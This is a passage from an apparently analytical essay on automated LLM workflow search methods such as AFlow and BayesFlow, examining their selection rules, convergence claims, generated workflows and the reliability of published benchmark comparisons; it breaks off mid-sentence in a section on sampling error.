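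It isn't clear how much the filter changed the validation set in practice. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, where repeated runs should rarely differ. Their published log of a search on MATH also suggests that nearly every validation question survived. Every score in it is a multiple of 1/595, which fits 119 questions run five times each. Before filtering, the validation set would have been about 123 questions, a fifth of their 617 problems.

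In each round, the program first selects a parent from the three best workflows so far and the blank template. The optimizer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then makes one edit to the parent, such as adding an operator or rewording a prompt. The optimizer's prompt includes the parent's code, the earlier edits to that parent and whether each one helped, and logs of wrong answers next to the expected ones. The program runs the edited workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the scores. Finally, it records the edit and the result with the parent, so that the optimizer can avoid repeating a failure.

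The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top three workflows haven't changed for five rounds. The software Zhang and colleagues released also defaults to 20 rounds and five validation runs.

The AFlow paper describes its method as a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a technique used in many game-playing programs, but the resemblance is fairly loose. A standard tree search walks down from the root, counts its visits to each branch, and updates every ancestor after each trial. AFlow can go directly to any of its best workflows, doesn't use visit counts to select one, and records each edit only with the immediate parent.

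### How strongly AFlow favours good workflows

Suppose there are *n* workflows to choose from, with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a highest score of $s_{\max}$. AFlow picks workflow *i* as the parent with probability

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{\exp(\alpha(s_i - s_{\max}))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\alpha(s_j - s_{\max}))}$$

The first term gives every workflow an equal chance, and the second favours high scores. The paper's main text sets *λ* to 0.2, so a fifth of the probability is spread evenly. It sets *α*, which controls how much a difference in scores matters, to 0.4. (An appendix has the two values the other way round.)

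If three workflows score 90, 92 and 93.5, their exponentials are exp(−1.4) ≈ 0.247, exp(−0.6) ≈ 0.549 and 1, which sum to about 1.795. The best workflow's probability of being selected is therefore 0.2/3 + 0.8 × 1/1.795 ≈ 0.512. If the program stores the same scores as fractions, the exponentials become exp(−0.014), exp(−0.006) and 1, which are nearly equal.

| Score | Chance of selection, scores in percent | Chance of selection, scores as fractions |
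|---|---|---|
| 90 | 17.7% | 33.1% |
| 92 | 31.1% | 33.4% |
| 93.5 | 51.2% | 33.5% |

The best workflow is about three times as likely as the worst to be the parent on the percentage scale, but on the fraction scale the program picks almost at random. The swapped values from the appendix, used on the percentage scale, give chances of about 27%, 33% and 40%, which fall between these two cases.

The scale of the scores matters even more for the blank template, which is always available and usually scores well below the others. If scores were expressed as fractions, the search would return to the blank template about a quarter of the time.

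Zhang and colleagues don't state the scale. Their MATH log stores scores as fractions, but the search may have multiplied them by 100 before applying the formula. The shape of the tree fits the percentage scale better, though one run isn't enough to be sure. Only two of the 18 edits in rounds 2 to 19 start from the blank template, and one of those is the first edit, which had no other parent available. Near-random selection would have produced five or six such edits on average.

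### One AFlow search, edit by edit

The same log shows how the search found its best workflow for MATH. The blank template scored 48.7% on the validation questions. In round 2, the optimizer added an operator called Programmer, which writes and runs Python code, and a call to write up the result. That raised the score to 52.4%. In round 3, it added an ensemble, which brought the score to 52.8%. In round 5, it added a more detailed written solution and reached 55.1%, which no later edit in the log beat.

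Some of these steps are very small. The edit in round 3 produced two more correct answers out of 595, but the program recorded it as a success and would have presented it to the optimizer as one.

The log also contains several attempts at the same idea. The optimizer tried adding an ensemble to the round-2 workflow three times, with nearly the same description each time, and the results scored 52.8%, 47.2% and 52.4%. In rounds 12 and 16, two edits to the same parent had identical descriptions, but one scored 52.1% and the other 0, presumably because the code didn't run. So a low score in AFlow's records may reflect a bad implementation of a good idea, and the optimizer could wrongly treat the idea itself as a failure.

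It's also hard to tell which part of an edit helped. The new prompt in round 2 asked for the final answer in the marked box that the MATH scoring program looks for, so some of the gain may have come from the box and not from the Python code. Zhang and colleagues give two explanations for round 8, which scored only 43.4%. The more plausible one is that the round-8 prompt asked for a concise answer without insisting on the box. The other is that the edit removed the Programmer operator, but round 8 started from the blank template, which never had that operator.

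The search on GSM8K followed a similar path. An ensemble raised the validation score from 85.9% to 88.7%, and the Programmer operator raised it to 91.6%. A prompt that asked for only a number, without units, added 1.7 points, and an instruction to double-check each step added 0.2. One unsuccessful edit added a reviewer that changed answers without reasoning about them first, much like the harmful checkers in hand-built pipelines. Another rephrased each problem before solving it, but overemphasized discounts.

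### BayesFlow builds workflows one step at a time

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow*, treat the search as a sampling problem. Instead of looking for the single best workflow, they want to draw workflows at random from a distribution that favours accurate ones. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that the optimizer model writes workflow *s* when asked for one, and let *R*(*s*) be the workflow's validation accuracy, between 0 and 1. Their target distribution is

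$$q(s) = \frac{p(s)\,e^{R(s)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. In Bayesian terms, *p* is the prior, meaning what the optimizer considers plausible before any testing, and *q* is the posterior, which also takes the test results into account.

BayesFlow builds each workflow from blocks of code, which the optimizer has to label "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. Choosing between unfinished workflows is difficult because half a workflow has no accuracy. BayesFlow deals with this by having the optimizer finish each one provisionally. A round without the refiner, which comes later, works like this:

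1. The optimizer adds one step to each of *N* partial workflows.
2. It completes each partial workflow *K* times. The program runs the completed versions on the validation questions and gives the partial workflow a weight equal to the average of exp(accuracy).
3. The program draws *N* partial workflows for the next round, with chances proportional to the weights. It can draw the same one several times and others not at all.

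In symbols, the weight of partial workflow *i* is

$$w^{(i)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(R^{(i,k)}\big)$$

where $R^{(i,k)}$ is the accuracy of its *k*-th completion.

These weights favor more accurate workflows only mildly. An accuracy of 0.6 gives a weight of exp(0.6) ≈ 1.82, and 0.7 gives exp(0.7) ≈ 2.01, about 10% more. A program choosing between the two would pick the more accurate one 52.5% of the time. Even a workflow that gets every question right has only 2.7 times the weight of one that gets every question wrong.

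BayesFlow also has a refiner, which favours good workflows more strongly. It picks one of the three best complete workflows, with probability proportional to exp(accuracy/0.1), and the optimizer then makes one substantial edit. The edited workflow joins the pool, and its opening steps can become one of the partial workflows for the next round. This lets the search repair a bad early step, which sampling alone can't do. The procedure closely resembles AFlow, and Yuan and colleagues say they based it on AFlow's selection rule.

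The table shows how often each rule would pick a workflow with 70% accuracy over one with 60%, if those were the only two available.

| Selection rule | Chance of picking the better workflow |
|---|---|
| BayesFlow, drawing partial workflows | 52.5% |
| BayesFlow, choosing a workflow to refine | 73.1% |
| AFlow, scores in percent | 88.6% |
| AFlow, scores as fractions | 50.8% |

In the main experiments, *N* was 10, *K* was 1, and the refiner produced 10 more workflows per round, for a total of up to 100 complete workflows over five rounds. The program tests each workflow once on the validation questions and returns the highest-scoring one. This final choice is therefore not random, and it probably selects for accuracy much more strongly than the weights do.

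How much variety the sampling adds is also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues report setting the optimizer's temperature to 0. If that is literally true, ten draws from the same prompt would produce almost identical workflows, and most of the variety would have to come from the refiner. Switching from 5 partial and 15 refined workflows per round to 15 partial and 5 refined barely changed the test scores.

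### What the convergence theorems cover

Yuan and colleagues say theirs is the first theoretical analysis in this field. Their first theorem applies only when the refiner is off. In that case, the distribution of the final workflows converges to *q* as *N* grows without limit, and the average accuracy under *q* is at least as high as under *p*, so sampling this way does no worse on average than asking the optimizer for a workflow.

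The second statement is correct, but the guaranteed gain may be tiny. If the accuracies of the workflows the optimizer writes are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, weighting each workflow by exp(accuracy) raises the average accuracy by exactly *σ*². With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the gain is 0.05² = 0.0025, or 0.25 percentage points.

The first statement doesn't seem to hold for the algorithm as published, because the algorithm counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose workflows have two steps and the optimizer is equally likely to start with step A or step B. Workflows that start with A get every question right, and those that start with B get every question wrong. Under *q*, the A workflows should make up *e*/(*e* + 1), or 73%, of the total, and the first round of resampling produces that share. In the second round, the program completes and scores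 the workflows again, and it again gives the A workflows *e* times the weight of the B workflows. The A workflows' share rises to $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%, however large *N* is.

Dividing each weight by the expected weight of the same opening steps in the previous round would remove the double counting. But the double counting may help in practice, because it makes selection favor better workflows more strongly. If one line of workflows keeps an accuracy of 0.7 and another 0.6 through all five rounds, the first line's 10% advantage in weight grows to 65% (exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65).

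With the refiner on, as in the main experiments, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence guarantee no longer applies. Their second theorem offers a weaker result. The limiting distribution is then a mixture,

$$\pi_T = \alpha\, q + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{rest}}$$

where *α* is the share of final workflows with no refined ancestor and $\pi_{\text{rest}}$ covers the others. (This *α* has nothing to do with the one in AFlow's formula.) The theorem says only that *α* is above zero. Since half of the candidates in each round come from the refiner, a workflow would avoid it in all five rounds with a probability of about (1/2)⁵, or 3%, if refined and unrefined candidates scored equally well.

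The theorem also limits how far the distribution can drift from *q*. It measures drift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same set of workflows. If the refiner changes the distribution by at most *ε* per round, the total drift over *T* rounds is at most (*T* − 1)*ε*, or 4*ε* for five rounds. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the five-round bound gives no information once *ε* reaches 0.25. A refiner that supplies half of the candidates could easily change the distribution by more than 0.25 per round.

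Both theorems are about the population of workflows as a whole. Neither guarantees anything about the top-scoring workflow, which is the only one the program returns.

### The workflows that the searches wrote

Most of these papers publish the code of their best workflows. The table gives the sizes of six of these workflows. The AFlow counts vary because the Programmer operator makes up to three attempts to write working code.

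| Search and benchmark | Stages | Calls | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow, GSM8K | Five solutions, selection, Python program | 7–9 | 7–9 |
| AFlow, MATH | Python program and write-up, three more solutions, selection | 6–8 | 6–8 |
| ADAS, HotpotQA | Three experts, two rounds of "retrieval", checking and revision, final decision | 14 | 14 |
| BayesFlow, HotpotQA | Analysis, evidence, reasoning, candidates, verification | 12 | about 17 |
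| BayesFlow, MATH | Plan, solution, verification, formatting | 4 | 6 |
| BayesFlow, GSM8K | Two solutions, one further answer, median | 2 | 3 |

BayesFlow's HotpotQA workflow resembles a hand-built pipeline. On the Mother Love Bone question, the first call would identify what the question needs, namely the singer who died and his earlier band. The second call, an "evidence finder", returns three sets of supporting sentences. For each set, a "logical reasoner" writes two lines of reasoning. A "precise answerer" turns each of the six lines into a short answer, and a final call picks the answer that the evidence supports best.

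The variety in this workflow comes mainly from its evidence stage. If one of the three extracts leaves out the paragraph on "Return to Olympus", the other two may still include it. All 12 prompts also contain the full problem text, so a later call can recover something the evidence finder missed. The first analysis remains a weak point because all three extracts depend on it.

The roles closely resemble the four in Cai and colleagues' hand-written pipeline for the same benchmark. The main difference is that BayesFlow's workflow runs its roles one after another and generates several versions at each middle stage.

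The ADAS workflow for HotpotQA, from a search that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison, is more elaborate. It includes a "Knowledge Retrieval Agent" that is told to retrieve information from a knowledge base, but the code doesn't connect it to one, so the model can use only the text in its prompt and what it learned in training. A second call then checks this material, also without outside sources.

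Zhang and colleagues criticise the workflow for accumulating information instead of breaking a multi-hop question into single hops. But AFlow's own HotpotQA workflow doesn't split the question either.

BayesFlow's MATH workflow follows the standard stages even more closely. A "mathematical strategist" writes two plans, an "expert mathematician" uses both to write two solutions, a "mathematical reviewer" compares the solutions, and a "LaTeX formatter" puts the answer in the required box. The formatter receives only the reviewer's output, not the problem, so it cannot check the answer.

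The GSM8K workflow from BayesFlow is mostly self-consistency. One call returns two step-by-step solutions, and a second call returns one more answer. Ordinary code extracts a number from each and takes the median, or middle value. When at least two of the three numbers agree, the median is that number, so it works as a majority vote. For the cookie problem, answers of 6, 6 and 8 give 6, and so do 4, 6 and 6. If all three answers differ, the code returns the middle one, though there is no particular reason to think it is right.

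The second call is supposed to be an independent check. Its prompt calls for "a different method than before" but doesn't include the earlier solutions, so the model can't identify which method to avoid. The prompt also restricts the answer to the final number, which discourages step-by-step reasoning. The number extraction takes the first number on the last line and doesn't allow for commas, so it would turn "1,234" into 1.

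AFlow's GSM8K workflow has a similar problem with its verification step. It makes five calls with the same prompt, and an ensemble call picks one of the five solutions. The Programmer operator then receives the chosen solution and writes a Python program for the problem. The code labels this step "verification", but the workflow returns the program's output without comparing it with the chosen solution. The chosen solution is meant to be the fallback if the program produces no output. But when all three attempts at a program fail, the published operator returns the word "error", which counts as output, so the workflow would submit "error" as its answer.

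The five calls may also add little, because five identical prompts to GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 should produce nearly identical solutions, leaving the ensemble hardly anything to choose between. Fixing the temperature simplified the search but prevented the optimizer from correcting this. BayesFlow lets the optimizer set the temperature of each call, and its HotpotQA workflow uses 0.7 for the reasoning stage and 0.2 for the short answers.

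A validation score wouldn't necessarily expose any of these flaws. The search keeps workflows that score well, and a workflow can do so even if its checker doesn't actually check anything.

### How much of the design comes from people

The searched workflows probably look so much like hand-built pipelines because people supply many of the parts. AFlow's operators include generating, formatting, reviewing and revising, ensembles, testing and programming, and several come directly from earlier hand-built methods. The optimizer's prompt also lists review, revision, ensembles and self-ask as recommended techniques, and includes a warning that a workflow can fail if its calls don't pass on enough context.

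Zhang and colleagues tested how much operators matter by removing them. The search reached 93.1% on GSM8K without operators and 93.5% with them, so they added at most a little on this benchmark. One workflow from that experiment solves the problem by algebra, with a diagram and by estimation, using one call each, and a fourth call compares the results. Because the three prompts differ, this design can produce varied answers even at temperature 0.

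Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they present this as the system independently evolving an ensemble. Removing the operators took away the ready-made code, but the system may still have taken the idea from the standard optimizer prompt, which explains what an ensemble is, including the use of different prompts and a check for the majority answer.

Yuan and colleagues go further and supply no such operators. Their optimizer gets one function that calls a model and, for programming tasks, another that runs code against tests. It still works from a carefully written prompt that fixes the workflow's format. When a workflow crashes, the optimizer also gets an instruction not to just catch the error and carry on, because that would make broken code appear to work.

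The optimizer's knowledge of how people build pipelines also affects the search. Both AFlow and BayesFlow used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training text almost certainly included descriptions of chain of thought, self-consistency and Self-Refine. In BayesFlow's formula, the factor exp(accuracy) can raise one workflow's probability relative to another's by at most 2.7 times, while the prior *p* can easily make a familiar design thousands of times more likely than a strange one. The target distribution therefore consists mostly of workflows that the optimizer would have written anyway. The refiner and the final selection can move away from them, but both start from the same pool.

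Finally, people choose the scoring function. This is easy for GSM8K or HotpotQA because the benchmarks come with answers. For open-ended tasks, Zhang and colleagues wrote a four-part scale and had GPT-4o grade the results on it. One task was to write a 20,000-word novel, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to do in a single response. After eight rounds, AFlow had a workflow that wrote an outline, then character profiles, and then the chapters, producing about 27,000 words. Three human graders gave it an average of 19.3 points out of 20, compared with 2 for the starting workflow. The search and the grading used the same single task, so the result doesn't show how the workflow would do on another novel. But splitting the work clearly helped here because the novel was too long for the model to attempt in one call, which isn't an issue for GSM8K, where each answer is a single number.

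## What the published score tables report

The best-known comparison of searched and hand-built workflows is the main table of the AFlow paper. Zhang and colleagues ran every method on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The scores are old, but later papers still compare their results with them. ADAS used the same optimizer model as AFlow but ran for 30 rounds instead of 20. Each score is an average over three runs on the test questions, reported as percent solved for GSM8K and MATH and as F1 for HotpotQA. The last column also includes three other benchmarks: DROP, whose questions about a passage often need counting or arithmetic, and the programming sets HumanEval and MBPP.

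| Method | GSM8K | HotpotQA | MATH | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting (IO) | 92.7 | 68.1 | 48.6 | 72.8 |
| CoT | 92.4 | 67.9 | 48.8 | 74.7 |
| CoT-SC, five samples | 92.7 | 68.9 | 50.4 | 76.0 |
| MedPrompt | 90.0 | 68.3 | 50.0 | 75.3 |
| MultiPersona | 92.8 | 69.2 | 50.8 | 75.1 |
| Self-Refine | 89.6 | 60.8 | 46.1 | 70.7 |
| ADAS | 90.8 | 64.5 | 35.4 | 67.2 |
| AFlow | 93.5 | 73.5 | 56.2 | 80.3 |

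### Where AFlow leads, and by how much

AFlow has the highest score in every column. Among the hand-built methods, MultiPersona comes closest on the three main benchmarks, trailing by 0.7 points on GSM8K, 4.3 on HotpotQA and 5.4 on MATH. The GSM8K gap is small partly because MultiPersona got only 7.2% of the problems wrong. AFlow got 6.5% wrong, which is about a tenth fewer errors, and the proportional reduction on MATH is similar. The 0.7-point gap could also be due to chance.

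Direct prompting scores about as well as chain of thought on all three benchmarks, probably because GPT-4o-mini writes out its steps on math problems even without instructions to do so.

Self-consistency also adds little. It gains 0.3 points over chain of thought on GSM8K, compared with almost 18 in the experiment that introduced the method. That experiment used a weaker model, which had more room to improve, and 40 samples instead of five. If Zhang and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 here too, the five samples would also have been nearly identical, so voting could rarely change the answer.

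Self-Refine scores below direct prompting on all three benchmarks, by 3.1 points on GSM8K, 7.3 on HotpotQA and 2.5 on MATH. The GSM8K loss is unsurprising, because checking rarely helps when the starting score is as high as 92.7%. The MATH loss is stronger evidence against the method, because about half of the first answers were wrong and revision still lowered the score. On HotpotQA, some of the loss may come from revised answers that are wordier but no less correct.

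ADAS also trails direct prompting on all three benchmarks, by 13.2 points on MATH. This is odd because ADAS normally starts with chain of thought in its archive and could have returned that. Either the winning workflow did much better on the validation questions than on the test ones, or something went wrong in the rerun.

### Relative gains and percentage points

Zhang and colleagues give AFlow's average improvement as 5.7% over hand-built methods and 19.5% over earlier automated search. Both figures are relative, and each compares AFlow's average with one other row of the table, CoT-SC for the first and ADAS for the second:

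$$\frac{80.3}{76.0} \approx 1.057 \qquad\qquad \frac{80.3}{67.2} \approx 1.195$$

In percentage points, AFlow's gains are 4.3 and 13.1. The 13.1-point gain is over ADAS, a weak baseline that averages 5.6 points less than direct prompting. AFlow gains 7.5 points over direct prompting. Zhang and colleagues also report a 57% improvement over ADAS on MATH and MBPP, which is again relative. In points, AFlow gains 20.8 on MATH and 30.0 on MBPP.

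AFlow leads CoT-SC by 4.3 points on average, but the gains are uneven. The lead is 9.8 points on MBPP and only 0.8 on GSM8K, and MBPP alone accounts for more than a third of the average.

*A2Flow* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports some gains in percentage points and others as relative percentages. The system extends AFlow by having a language model derive the operators from worked examples, so people don't have to write them. The reported gains over AFlow are 2.4% on average, 4.5% on DROP and 4.1% on MATH. The DROP gain is in points (85.1 against 80.6). The other two are relative, equivalent to 1.9 points on average and 2.3 points on MATH. The reported gain of 19.3% on household and crafting games is also relative, from an average of 32.2 to 38.4.

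Most of the scores in Zhao and colleagues' main table are also reused. The rows for all six hand-built methods and ADAS match Zhang and colleagues' table to the decimal. The AFlow row differs only in its HumanEval score, which is 90.9 instead of 94.7, and its average, which is 79.6 instead of 80.3. With the original average, A2Flow's lead over AFlow shrinks from 1.9 points to 1.2. Zhao and colleagues write that A2Flow is the best on every benchmark except HumanEval, but its 92.4 is the highest HumanEval score in their table. Their statement would be correct with AFlow's original score of 94.7.

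On GSM8K and HotpotQA, A2Flow scores 93.8 and 74.1, which is 0.3 and 0.6 points above AFlow.

### The same baseline in three papers

Two papers from 2026 report new measurements with GPT-4o-mini. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* introduces OneFlow, a search in which a second model reviews each proposed workflow and tries to make it cheaper. *HierFlow*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, presents a system that runs a new search for every question. It has no validation questions for scoring candidate workflows, so it runs the candidates and has a language model judge the results.

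The table shows two simple baselines and AFlow in each paper.

| Source | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, CoT-SC | GSM8K, AFlow | MATH, direct | MATH, CoT-SC | MATH, AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 92.7 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* | 87.0 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 51.3 | 37.7 | 55.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 87.4 | 87.9 | 91.2 | 47.3 | 49.2 | 51.4 |

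AFlow's gain over direct prompting on GSM8K is 0.8 points in the first paper, 6.6 in the second and 3.8 in the third. The direct-prompting score varies by 5.7 points between papers and the AFlow score by 2.4, so most of the variation in the gain comes from the baseline.

These differences can change the ranking. HierFlow scores 92.7 on GSM8K, which is 5.3 points above direct prompting in its own table but equal to direct prompting in Zhang and colleagues' table. On MATH, HierFlow scores 53.7, which is above the 51.4 listed for AFlow but below AFlow's original score of 56.2.

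Different test questions probably aren't the cause. GSM8K has 1,319 official test problems, and four-fifths of that is 1,055. Every GSM8K score in Li and colleagues' table corresponds to a whole number of right answers out of 1,055, which fits the same 1:4 split that Zhang and colleagues describe. (Li and colleagues say that they averaged three runs. Such averages would land on a whole number of answers only about a third of the time, so the table may actually show single runs.)

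Li and colleagues say that they used F1 for HotpotQA, but the same arithmetic casts doubt on this. All their scores, such as 67.25, 70.13 and 71.75, are multiples of 0.125, rounded to two decimals, as they would be if each were the percentage of 800 questions answered correctly. Averages of 800 partial-credit scores would almost never all fall on these steps. The column probably records a right-or-wrong measure, in which case it can't be compared with F1 scores from the other papers.

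That leaves prompts and answer extraction as the most likely causes of the gap on GSM8K. AFlow's search on GSM8K supports this. It started from a validation score much closer to 87 than to 92.7 and gained 1.7 points just by asking for a bare number. An extra instruction in Zhang and colleagues' direct prompt could explain much of the gap, though the validation questions are different.

The self-consistency scores in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* are harder to explain. Plain chain of thought gets 87.1 on GSM8K and 50.9 on MATH in that paper. Taking five samples raises the GSM8K score by 5.5 points and lowers the MATH score by 13.2. The temperature was 0 for all methods, so voting should barely change either score. The step that combines the samples may return a bare answer, which would suit GSM8K but not MATH, where the answer should be in a marked box. This is a guess, but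 it would explain both changes, whereas a better or worse vote would not.

The MultiPersona row in that table also looks like a copying error. Its averages are the same as chain of thought's on five of the six benchmarks, and on three of those five the standard deviations are also identical. Two different methods are very unlikely to agree that closely, so the MultiPersona scores in this table are best ignored.

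Some findings are consistent across papers. Self-Refine and ADAS also score below direct prompting on GSM8K, HotpotQA and MATH in Li and colleagues' table. On MATH, the best searched workflow leads the best hand-built method by a fairly stable margin: 5.4 points in the first paper, 4.3 in the second and 3.7 in the third. On GSM8K the lead varies more, at 0.7, 1.0 and 4.8 points. The second paper describes the searched workflows as substantially better than manual baselines, which is a generous description of leads of 1.0 point on GSM8K and 2.3 points on HotpotQA.

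That paper also reports that OneFlow with Claude 3.5 Haiku beats direct prompting by 5.5 points on GSM8K, 11.2 on HotpotQA and 18.4 on MATH. The comparison includes no other hand-built method, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a single chain-of-thought call would have achieved.

### BayesFlow's strange baselines

Yuan and colleagues tested BayesFlow with two executors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Several of the simple baseline scores in their table are far too low to reflect what the models can do.

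With Qwen, direct prompting solves 24.7% of GSM8K problems and chain of thought solves 90.6%. With Claude, self-consistency scores lower than a single chain of thought, with an F1 of 21.8 versus 45.1 on HotpotQA and an accuracy of 24.3% versus 77.4% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

Voting can't cause a drop like the last one. Yuan and colleagues took three samples per question. If at least two of the three are right, the vote is right, so a question with a wrong vote has at most one right sample. If *V* is the share of questions that the vote gets right, the average accuracy *A* of the individual samples can therefore be at most

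$$A \le V + \frac{1-V}{3}$$

With *V* = 0.243, that gives about 0.50. But single chains of thought were right 77.4% of the time, and a vote over equally good samples should have been right on at least 66% of the questions. Some step between sampling and scoring must have lost right answers, perhaps the code that collects the votes or the rule that reads the final letter.

The HotpotQA score is consistent with right answers buried in long sentences. If the gold answer has two words and a sentence of 16 words contains both, its F1 is

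$$\frac{2 \times 2}{16 + 2} \approx 0.22$$

A model that found nearly every answer but always replied at this length would score about 22. Qwen scores 21.5 with direct prompting and 21.9 with chain of thought, and Claude scores 21.8 with self-consistency. A shared formatting problem could easily produce such similar scores, while it would be a strange coincidence for such different models to be equally bad at finding the answers.

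The scores also vary a lot between runs. Claude's standard deviation on HotpotQA is 12.0 points for direct prompting and 17.9 for chain of thought. Yuan and colleagues attribute a similar spread for AFlow, 18.4 points, to the search occasionally failing to produce an effective workflow. But the two prompting baselines involve no search, so at least part of the instability probably has another cause.

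Qwen's 24.7 on GSM8K may instead reflect a direct prompt that made the model give its answer immediately. Qwen would then have had to do several steps of arithmetic without writing them down, which is hard for a small model. Claude's scores fit this explanation. With direct prompting, it scores only 5.2 points lower than with chain of thought on GSM8K, but about 20 points lower on each of the two multiple-choice benchmarks, where a parser should easily find the answer letter. A parser that misread Qwen's replies could also produce the 24.7. Yuan and colleagues took the baseline prompts from the code that Hu and colleagues released with ADAS, and a rerun that saved the raw replies could show which explanation is right.

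Either way, "direct prompting" here seems to be a different baseline from the one in the AFlow table, where GPT-4o-mini scored the same with and without an instruction to reason.

### Gains by type of answer

If answer format explains the low baseline scores, BayesFlow's advantage should be small on benchmarks where the answer is a number or a letter and large where it is a phrase or a formula. The table compares BayesFlow with the highest-scoring of the three simple methods on each benchmark. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

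| Benchmark | Expected answer | Claude, best simple method | Claude, BayesFlow | Qwen, best simple method | Qwen, BayesFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Number | 96.0 | 96.0 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| GPQA | Letter | 65.8 | 69.2 | 34.4 | 35.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Letter | 77.4 | 81.8 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| DROP | Number, name or date | 81.5 | 90.8 | 32.2 | 78.6 |
| HotpotQA | Name or phrase | 57.4 | 77.5 | 27.1 | 70.1 |
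| MATH | Formula or number in a box | 45.0 | 69.4 | 17.6 | 49.1 |

BayesFlow gains between 0 and 4.4 points on the first three benchmarks and between 9.3 and 46.4 points on the last three.

The large gains on DROP, HotpotQA and MATH appear only alongside the low baselines. In Zhang and colleagues' table, AFlow beats the best hand-built method by only 1.8 points on DROP, 4.3 on HotpotQA and 5.4 on MATH. Workflows may help more on these benchmarks because many of their questions need several steps, but that would not explain AFlow's small gains, and BayesFlow gains little on GPQA, which is also hard.

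Claude's MATH scores also suggest that some correct answers were not credited. Direct prompting scores 40.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in BayesFlow's table and 48.6% with GPT-4o-mini in AFlow's, on problems selected by the same rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is newer and much stronger, so it probably solved more problems than its score shows. The formatting steps in BayesFlow's MATH and HotpotQA workflows would recover credit for such answers.

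Correct formatting is useful, particularly when another program has to read the answer. But adding a sentence to a single prompt can often correct the format too, so these gains are weak evidence about whether a question needs several calls.

### The claim of up to 65 points

Yuan and colleagues report in their abstract that BayesFlow improves on zero-shot prompting (prompting without worked examples) by up to 65 percentage points. This figure matches the result on GSM8K with Qwen, where BayesFlow scores 90.6 and direct prompting scores 24.7. Their chain-of-thought prompt is also zero-shot and scores 90.6, so BayesFlow shows no gain over it in this comparison.

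The claimed gain of up to 9 points over earlier searches is better supported. It comes from MATH with Claude, where BayesFlow scores 69.4 and AFlow 60.1, and AFlow's search had the same chance to learn the answer format. BayesFlow's average lead over AFlow with Claude, 4.6 points over six benchmarks, calls for more caution. Half of that lead comes from HotpotQA, where AFlow's average of 63.7 includes the failed runs. AFlow is half a point ahead on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro.

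Searches can also score lower when other researchers rerun them. AFlow scored 83.4% on MBPP with GPT-4o-mini in its original paper, but 75.5% with the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Yuan and colleagues had changed the optimizer's prompt for programming tasks, and the test questions may differ. Even so, a stronger executor should have raised the score. This suggests that a competitor's rerun can understate how well a search performs, as it can for a simple prompt.

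### What "hand-built" means in these tables

The tables label their non-searched methods "manual" or "manually designed". Nearly all of these are general prompting methods, such as chain of thought, self-consistency, Self-Refine and debate. They were not designed for the specific tasks in the benchmarks, such as two-hop questions about Wikipedia or competition mathematics. MedPrompt is more specialised, but it was designed for medical exams, and none of the six benchmarks in the AFlow table is one.

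Zhang and colleagues themselves distinguish general workflows from domain-specific ones in their review of earlier work, and they cite several domain-specific ones for mathematics and programming. One is a method for math word problems whose title reports a score above 97% on GSM8K, presumably with a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. Another is AlphaCodium, a hand-built pipeline that tests the code it writes and repairs failures. Zhang and colleagues say that AFlow produced a workflow very similar to AlphaCodium's on MBPP, and they present this as evidence that the search can match expert designs. However, neither method is in the score table, so readers can't see how AFlow compares with them.

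The omission matters most on MBPP, where AFlow has its largest lead. AFlow's MBPP workflow can test its code on each problem's first test case, while the hand-built methods, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, only prompt the model. On GSM8K and MATH, AFlow's workflows can run Python, while the hand-built methods do their arithmetic in text. Some of AFlow's lead on all three benchmarks may therefore come from the tools rather than the search.

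A search can also improve a workflow by testing it repeatedly on validation questions. From its logs of wrong answers, AFlow's optimizer can learn that HotpotQA answers should be just a name. An engineer who read 20 failures would probably notice this too and add a line to the prompt. A fairer comparison would give the engineer the same validation questions, the same tools and a few hours to work, but none of these tables includes such a comparison.

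A hand-built pipeline tailored to the task wouldn't necessarily score much higher than a generic prompt. Cai and colleagues' four-role pipeline is far more tailored to HotpotQA than Self-Refine is, yet before tuning it scored barely higher than a single chain-of-thought call.

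## Sampling error, selection and flaws in the benchmarks

AFlow's leads over the best hand-built method would have been somewhat larger or smaller if the tests had used different questions of the same kind. The size of the change depends mainly on the number of test questions, which was about 1,055 for GSM8K, 800 for HotpotQA and 494 for MATH.

### How large a lead has to be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a large, imaginary pool of similar questions. A score on the sample is then an estimate of the accuracy on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate. For *n* right-or-wrong questions and an accuracy of *p*, it is

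$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of AFlow's score on GSM8K is √(0.935 × 0.065 / 1,055), or about 0.8 points. On MATH it is about 2.2 points, because there are fewer questions and the score is closer to 50%. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so AFlow's 56.2 on MATH is compatible with a true accuracy from about 52 to 61. For HotpotQA the formula gives 1.6 points, which is an upper limit because F1 gives partial credit, and partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average.

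The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If each method had answered its own random set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

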